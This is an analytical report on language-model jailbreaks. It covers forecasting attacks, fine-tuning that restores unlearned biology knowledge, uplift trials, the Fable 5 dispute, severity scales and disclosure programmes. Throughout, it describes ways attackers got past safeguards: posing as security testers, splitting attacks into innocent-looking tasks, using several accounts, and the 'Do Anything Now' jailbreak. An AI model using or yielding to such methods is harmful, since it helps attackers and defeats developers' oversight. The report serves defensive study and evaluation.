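In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from failed attempts by estimating how likely each prompt was to get a harmful answer if someone sent it many times. Many prompts that almost always failed still had a small chance of success, and much of the risk came from the few prompts with the highest chances.

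They also found that these highest chances grow predictably. Each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, the logarithm of the best prompt's chance of success moves closer to zero by about the same factor. For example, if the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000, the logarithm has moved a quarter of the way to zero. If it moves a quarter of the remaining way with each of the next two tenfold increases, the best of 100,000 prompts should work about 2% of the time.

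Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. This helps developers estimate how a model will fare with many more users. But the method assumes that later prompts resemble those in the test, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt.

### Tests that alter the model

Testing a model with prompts can show only that its worst behaviour is at least as bad as the worst answer found so far. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares prompt attacks with attacks that alter the model itself.

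Researchers tested 65 versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, each treated with one of eight unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Five of their attacks searched for effective prompts, and six altered the model. Of those six, two disturbed the model's internal states, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, one of them on harmless encyclopaedia text. The researchers measured success by accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so an attack had to obtain correct answers, not just compliance.

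The original model scored 70%. The most successful unlearning method reduced this to 26%, about the same as guessing, and left the model's general abilities mostly intact. Altering the model raised the score to 66%, but the best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a tester who used prompts alone might well have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

With the most successful version of each of the eight methods, the best prompt attack produced scores between 27% and 39%, and the best alteration produced scores between 36% and 71%. Only one method kept the score below 57% after every alteration, and it had impaired the model's fluency.

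Most of the knowledge was very likely still in the weights before the attacks, because the models can hardly have learned so much biology from so little text. The stronger attacks fine-tuned the models on biology papers, which could in principle have taught them the answers, but no attack used more than 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single weight update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

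The better of the two stronger fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. AISI then supplied a private attack that the researchers who prepared the models had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 versions. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve in most cases, but the exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

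Che and colleagues also tried to predict how well the best prompt attack would work on each version. Using four other prompt attacks as predictors, they got a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual results. The correlation rose to 0.83 when the four could also include attacks that alter the model. This useful but modest gain increased the variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

They repeated the comparison with nine Llama 3 versions, using harmful requests instead of biology questions. Eight were trained to refuse, and the ninth was trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but with so few versions there was no clear correlation between how well the two kinds of attack worked. All the versions in both experiments came from the same small model, so the pattern might not hold for other models.

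The developer of a hosted model can treat the best prompt attack as a lower limit on the worst case and the best fine-tuning attack as a rough upper limit. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its worst case is at least as bad as what fine-tuning reveals.

### Sound inferences about the weights

A jailbroken answer is good evidence of knowledge in the weights if it is correct and the model could not have taken it from the prompt or a search tool. One correct answer may still be luck, especially if the tester kept trying until a judge approved an answer. Testers can largely exclude luck by asking many questions with known answers and checking that the model does clearly better than chance. If testers know only that the model didn't refuse, they have learned nothing about the knowledge in its weights.

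A wrong answer from a jailbroken model is poor evidence that the weights lack the right one, because the jailbreak itself may have caused the error. If every jailbreak fails, the model may lack the knowledge or may just be well defended. The failures do suggest that attackers with similar methods and budgets would also fail, which matters to the developer of a hosted model.

To argue that a model lacks some harmful knowledge, testers need low scores from a version that doesn't refuse to answer, such as SecureBio's railfree copy of GPT-5.6 Sol. The case is stronger if the scores stay low after serious attempts to raise them by fine-tuning. Testers also have to check that the model still works on other subjects, since a model that can barely write will fail a biology test even if its weights contain the knowledge.

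## When knowledge a jailbreak can reach becomes a real danger

A correct answer from a jailbroken model does no damage until somebody acts on it. The fourth premise, that attackers gain real uplift from what they reach, therefore covers only part of what makes a released model dangerous. For harm to occur, all of these conditions have to hold:

- Someone wants to cause it.
- That person has access to the model.
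- They have a working way past its safeguards.
- The model gives them uplift over books, search engines, other people and other models.
- They can complete the remaining practical steps, such as buying materials, building something and avoiding arrest.

Harm is no more likely than the least likely of these conditions, but the risk is hard to estimate because the conditions are linked. A novice has the most to gain from a model's help but will probably fail at the practical steps. A state laboratory can manage those steps, but its staff already know much of what the model could tell them. The most worrying users may be in between, such as a group that has money and some training but lacks one or two specialists.

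Jailbreak testing covers only whether someone can get past the safeguards. The other conditions for real danger depend partly on how the developer releases the model, and on whether it only answers questions or works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself with software tools.

| Condition | Hosted chatbot | Hosted agent with tools | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The developer may notice signs of it | The developer may notice, but each task can look innocent | The developer sees nothing |
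| Access | An account, which the developer can close | An account, which the developer can close | A download, which nobody can take back |
| Way past the safeguards | A jailbreak that defeats refusals and any classifiers | The same, or splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks | Brief fine-tuning that removes refusals |
| Uplift | Advice | Advice and finished work | Depends on the model and any further training |
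| Practical steps left | Nearly all | Few in a cyberattack, most for a physical weapon | As for a chatbot or agent, plus running the model |

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add a classifier or withdraw the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that access to Claude Fable 5 stopped within days of its launch after an alleged jailbreak. Once people have copied an open-weight model, its developer can't take either step for those copies.

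Uplift is the most disputed condition. Sceptics point out that most harmful information is already public. For example, a person with internet access could answer any of Souly and colleagues' 313 harmful test requests within an hour. Some attackers also use chatbots for things that hardly matter to the attack. DW reports that a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025.

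Others reply that finding information is seldom the hardest part. Someone also has to pick out the relevant facts, recognise the wrong ones, work out why a step failed and do the work itself. A model can do some of this for a user, which a library can't, and an agent can do more. Experiments partly support both positions, and the results depend heavily on whether the work happens in a laboratory or on a computer.

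### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory uplift. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

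The participants had five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured uplift with one of the main obstacles removed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

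The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 model users did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). With so few successes, this result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

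They therefore also ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that model access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% probability that models helped at all.

Partial progress also suggests that models helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and model users had a higher completion rate than other participants on 21 of them. The clearest difference in final success was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Model users also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Even this difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it met the threshold among participants who attended nearly every session.

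The models were least helpful when the work required exact details. In a DNA assembly task, they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used the models requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

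This is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 did not make most novices competent virologists. It's weaker evidence about the worst case, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants had only four hours of training in using models, and a determined group might have more time and skill. But the trial provided a stocked laboratory and treated the tasks separately, so a real attacker would face obstacles the participants didn't.

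Most of the novices who could use OpenAI's o3 in the trial still failed, even though o3 scored about twice as high as the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. Models have improved since then, but the trial suggests that higher scores on written questions may not help much in a laboratory. More accurate DNA sequences might help more.

### Novices at a computer

When the work is answering questions or writing code, models help novices far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with or without models. The longest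 tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison may overstate how well the novices did. The participants also knew whether they had a model, and a few found some test questions online.

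The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants weren't getting the best available help. A malicious novice might have the same problem, though it would shrink if they learned when to accept the model's answer.

Safeguards provided little protection in this study. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that has both peaceful and harmful uses. But many of the questions resembled ordinary research problems, so the models might still have refused to help with an openly stated plan to make a weapon.

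The 4.16 from the written test and the 1.42 from the laboratory measure different things, but the gap between them is plausible. On a written test, the user can submit the model's answer as it is, while in a laboratory the user still has to carry out the instructions and notice when they are wrong. If that explanation is right, uplift should be greatest for harms that happen entirely on computers, such as hacking and fraud.

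Developers also run their own trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift for novices on bioweapons acquisition, which contributed to the company's decision to give that model stricter safeguards. Earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that evaluations of its 2025 models clearly showed they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For current models, the company considers the evidence "no longer certain". Anthropic restricted a wide range of biology requests on Fable 5 because it could not rule out such help, although this uncertainty does not show that the models can provide it.

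### Training an open-weight model towards harm

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that developers of open-weight models should test the modifications an attacker could feasibly make. OpenAI did this before releasing the models, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it further. To imitate this attacker, they first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to answer difficult biology questions while browsing the web, and separately to solve puzzles from hacking competitions.

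In biology, the altered gpt-oss model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the others. On tests run by SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI rates a model "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level, and its safety advisers concluded that the altered model was too.

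Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. This fits the second premise, since much of the ability was already there. By contrast, the original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not improve its scores, and extra training barely helped. Every version scored zero on simulated computer networks unless it received hints. The models mainly lacked general skills for long tasks, such as managing time and following up promising approaches, and no jailbreak could have supplied those skills.

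The study was a much better test for this kind of release than a jailbreak test would have been, but it doesn't set a firm upper limit on the danger. OpenAI's specialised training sets were fairly small, and its tools were simple. An attacker may have better data or methods, possibly years later, when the weights will still be available.

OpenAI also considered how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Reflection later used a similar argument to defend releasing Beam. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one appears to add little. Developers therefore also need to judge a model's absolute risk.

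### Misuse of hosted models

Real cases show whether attackers met all the conditions, although most detailed accounts come from the companies whose models they used. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, a coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

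To get past Claude's refusals, the attackers told it that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. This counts as a jailbreak, though it required no strange formatting or optimised text. A test that examined each request alone could easily have missed it.

Claude mainly added labour and speed. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. Most of the hacking tools were open source, which supports the sceptics' point about public information. But the model chose and operated those tools across many targets, which would otherwise have taken a team of skilled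 people. Its results also included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check them.

A model can also supply skills that an attacker lacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The company later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic found that high-risk users now differed from the rest in how well they organised AI systems to carry out an attack, and no longer in technical skill.

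An attacker who gets a model's help with a physical weapon still has to build and test it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of software engineers while developing guided weapons. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it got others through by hiding their purpose and splitting the work across sessions. The group already had hardware and some expertise, so the model filled a gap in an existing programme. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

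Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude. Banning a user ends their access to a hosted model, but the developer cannot take back what the model has already produced.

The biology cases in the same report are harder to classify, because the users were working scientists and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, whose help Anthropic describes as "primarily clerical". The safeguards reduced how much the models helped, although they did not stop the project.

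Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, without a jailbreak. No classifier blocked this, because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus. But knowing how to weaken a virus can also help someone strengthen one. The user reached the model through a reseller that hid its customers' identities.

A different reseller took biology requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. One company's refusals therefore provide limited protection if another company offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

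Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and does not present them as typical. They also include only misuse that the company detected, so they can't show how common successful misuse is.

### Jailbreak training in extremist groups

The best-known evidence of organised jailbreak training comes from Antonia Juelich, a University of Cambridge researcher. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They told her that both main factions used commercial models to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices. ASIS International reports that the factions had AI teams of 5 to 20 people.

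One faction is affiliated with Islamic State. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State has offered jailbreak training since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders to get past safety filters. Interviewees described jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and the use of several accounts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, since the organisation shares technical skills among them.

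The fighters often valued AI for helping them avoid mistakes. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one of them says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). This supports the view that correcting and adapting public information can be more useful than the information itself. But a fighter's belief that a chatbot's advice was accurate doesn't show that it was, or that the group would have failed without it.

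All these outlets rely on the same study, so they do not confirm one another. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's more limited conclusion that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". Her study depends on the memory and honesty of people who had already left the groups, so their accounts may describe older models with weaker safeguards than today's. The claim that extremists have taught one another jailbreaks is credible, but the interviews cannot establish how many attacks these jailbreaks made possible or more deadly.

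Some users may not need such training. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, tested models with simple, single questions and found that many gave meaningful help towards making a bomb or planning a mass-casualty attack. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), by the organisation's director, examines another route, the use of open-weight models with their refusals removed. A group with such a model would need suitable hardware and someone able to run it, but not an account that a developer could close.

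## How jailbreaks are rated and reported

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to judge how serious it is and how fast to act. Others may judge the same report very differently. In June 2026, the US government treated a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor. They had no agreed scale for severity, and Anthropic published a draft of one within weeks.

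### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use, whereas Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic also claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore give its user roughly the capabilities that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

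On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called Trump administration officials about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Sources said the researchers had used a jailbreak to reach parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it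 suspended both models for everyone.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and gave access only to routine defensive work.

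This is fairly good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report would have given an attacker little new information. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers may have tried it only on flaws that were easy to find, and it might have worked on harder ones. Anthropic also does not describe how it prompted the weaker models, and a flaw is usually easier to find once someone knows it is there.

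US officials seem to have worried more about what the underlying model could do. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more alarming than the same gap in a weaker model's, even if it let through only ordinary answers. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

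Anthropic's description of the finding changed somewhat. During the talks with the administration, Anthropic officials said it did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By the end of the month, the company was calling it a bypass and had trained a classifier to stop it.

Amazon has said little in public. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that Amazon does not share details of those discussions. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its reasons for raising the alarm are not obvious.

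Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask and that the model is meant to help with. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also calls the jailbreak minor at most, but admits it knows very little about the specifics.

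The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic, which built the safeguards, reports that CAISI's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong". That judgment covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't settle how serious Amazon's finding was. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and didn't find one, which is independent evidence of the safeguards' strength but doesn't rule out narrow weaknesses.

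### Which requests Fable 5 should block

The disagreement was partly about what Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to stop. In a second post, published once the model was back, Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply.
- High-risk dual uses are part of a security professional's normal work but imitate an attack, such as breaking into a system or developing an exploit.
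- Low-risk dual uses tend towards defence, such as scanning public systems or finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and studying for a certificate.

Anthropic wants the classifiers to block everything in the first two categories. The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests, and some benign ones by mistake. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a harmful request, but it annoys people doing legitimate work.

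Anthropic also uses the margin to classify jailbreaks. It counts a jailbreak as minor if it gets answers only to requests inside the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones just beyond it. It ranks narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, above minor ones, and universal jailbreaks above both. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

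Amazon's finding fits there less neatly than Anthropic suggests. Most of it was vulnerability finding, which counts as low-risk if other models can find the same flaws. But exploit development is on the high-risk list, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The classifiers should therefore probably have blocked the one exploit demonstration based on the type of request, even though eight weaker models could write the same code. A demonstration can be far from a usable attack, which may be why Anthropic was not troubled by it.

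### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Software security has long had a standard for rating flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a security problem nobody will fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that organisations can decide what to deal with first. Jailbreaks appear to be such a problem, since Anthropic says that making a model fully robust to them is probably impossible.

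Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

Anthropic uses the term "capability gain" for the uplift an attacker gets from one successful use of a jailbreak. The top score, 4, is for output that is at the level of a domain expert or significantly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. Many attack success rates don't account for this.

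Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. An early ChatGPT jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" was at the other extreme. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, people could add it to almost any text to get an answer to a restricted question.

Ease of weaponisation measures how little work an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack. The relevant skill is using language models, because capability gain already covers knowledge of hacking. Scores range from low for techniques that need many retries and careful prompting to high for those that work on the first or second try.

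Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. Anthropic can raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor skips the addition and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

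Anthropic illustrates that exception with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model at that time and the model had found the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The capability gain would therefore be above zero, and the other three scores would count. Breadth would add nothing if the technique found only this flaw, but Anthropic could still raise the level because its listed reasons for doing so include a new critical flaw in widely deployed software.

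Now suppose that someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell. The flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known the technique is. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the level is different because the attacker now has other ways to find the flaw.

Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. The prompt was reportedly very simple, which would score high for ease of weaponisation, but the assessor would stop before scoring that criterion. The scale would not have ended the dispute of June 2026, because officials and Anthropic would first have had to agree on the capability gain, which they were already disputing, and on whether to score the answers in Amazon's report or everything the technique might unlock.

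The moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, because blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere achieves little. But a jailbreak's level can then fall without anyone fixing it, for example because another company's model has weak safeguards. And as Wallace and colleagues warned about open-weight releases, many small additions can still add up.

Because Anthropic's scale adds the scores, a zero for discoverability lowers a jailbreak's total but does not bring it to zero, even though attackers cannot use a technique they cannot obtain. This is a sensible precaution, since a secret technique may leak or someone else may find it. A jailbreak's level could also rise as soon as its discoverer publishes it.

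Another existing score works on quite different principles. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a technique from 0 to 10 according to how many companies and models it affects, how many harmful subjects it works for, and the fidelity of the output:

*score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies + 0.15 × share of models + 0.3 × share of subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)*

In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five companies' products, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95. 0DIN scores a jailbreak higher if it works on many companies' models, while Anthropic scores it lower if other models provide the same output. 0DIN's score is more useful for judging how widespread a weakness is, and Anthropic's for judging what an attacker would gain from it.

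### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November 2026, it released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cybersecurity. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the framework rates jailbreaks on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These four factors correspond closely to Anthropic's axes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents "strikingly similar", though it has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

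Jailbreaks are scored from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and discovery make up its likelihood. Severity and likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
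| Lowest breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted |
| Hardest to discover | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |
| Effect of capability gain on the result | A score of zero ends the assessment | Acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |

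The change in the last row is probably the most important. If an assessor adds four scores, a jailbreak that adds little capability but is broad, easy and public can rank above one that gives experts serious help but is narrow and secret. Anthropic's draft prevents this only when the capability gain is exactly zero. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important dimension and uses it to limit the effect of the others.

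The definition of the top score for capability gain also differs. If a jailbreak made the model much worse at hacking, through the kind of accuracy loss Nikolić and colleagues measured, it should score below 3 under the Forum's definition, even if the model complied every time.

Like Anthropic, the Forum compares what a jailbreak provides with what attackers can already get without it. Illegal services will flood a website with traffic for a fee, so a jailbreak that only helps someone do that scores zero for capability gain. It would score higher if the model made the attack better than anything on sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary security practices and platform policies should deal with it.

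Critics have focused on who is writing the rules. When Anthropic's proposal appeared, Techzine said the company was trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. The scale is less the work of one company now that the Forum is involved, but the Forum's members still sell the models whose jailbreaks they would rate. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the framework before then.

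Other organisations rate models instead of individual jailbreaks. Together with its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out attacks that any leading model should withstand. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), states that failing shows that publicly documented techniques can break a model, but passing does not show that it is secure. A buyer or regulator may find such a test more useful than a severity level, which covers only jailbreaks that someone has already reported.

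### How findings reach developers

A severity scale is of little use if nobody reports the jailbreak. In the Fable 5 affair, Amazon called government officials, according to Axios, but few researchers could do that. Most depend on the developer's own reporting channel, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these channels are poor. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers. Both also stand to benefit if developers pay more attention to outside testers.

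OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. The agreements do not make clear whether a researcher who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

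Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 than about biological and chemical ones. When the model returned, the company opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform many organisations use to receive reports of security flaws. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since biological and chemical jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous. The government's intervention had just given Anthropic a strong reason to show that it took cyber reports seriously.

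Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers to collect reports through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, neither of which let them describe a jailbreak method rather than a particular bad answer. They also dispute that fixes must take a long time, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

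SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he could not tell whether the company had ignored the problem.

Even when a developer responds, it usually grades the report itself, using criteria that outsiders cannot see. A finding that one company considers top severity might hardly interest another. FAR.AI has personal contacts at several developers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that these companies listen but contest the severity of its findings and promise no action. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate findings as less severe. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic was judging its own product when it called Amazon's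 finding minor, though it may well have been right.

Legal risk may also discourage developers from engaging. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company that documents its model's dangers could create evidence for a later negligence case. Researchers are also at risk, because trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and promises not to pursue good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

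In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement.

### Reasons for secrecy and a proposed clearing house

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions before it is fixed would let anyone use it, and the answers it obtained may be dangerous even after the fix. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* gives similar reasons for having experts review all its material on AI and cyber threats before publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements guard against early publication, but they object that current agreements last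 indefinitely and also hide information that wouldn't help attackers, such as how many serious jailbreaks a company has received and how long it took to fix them.

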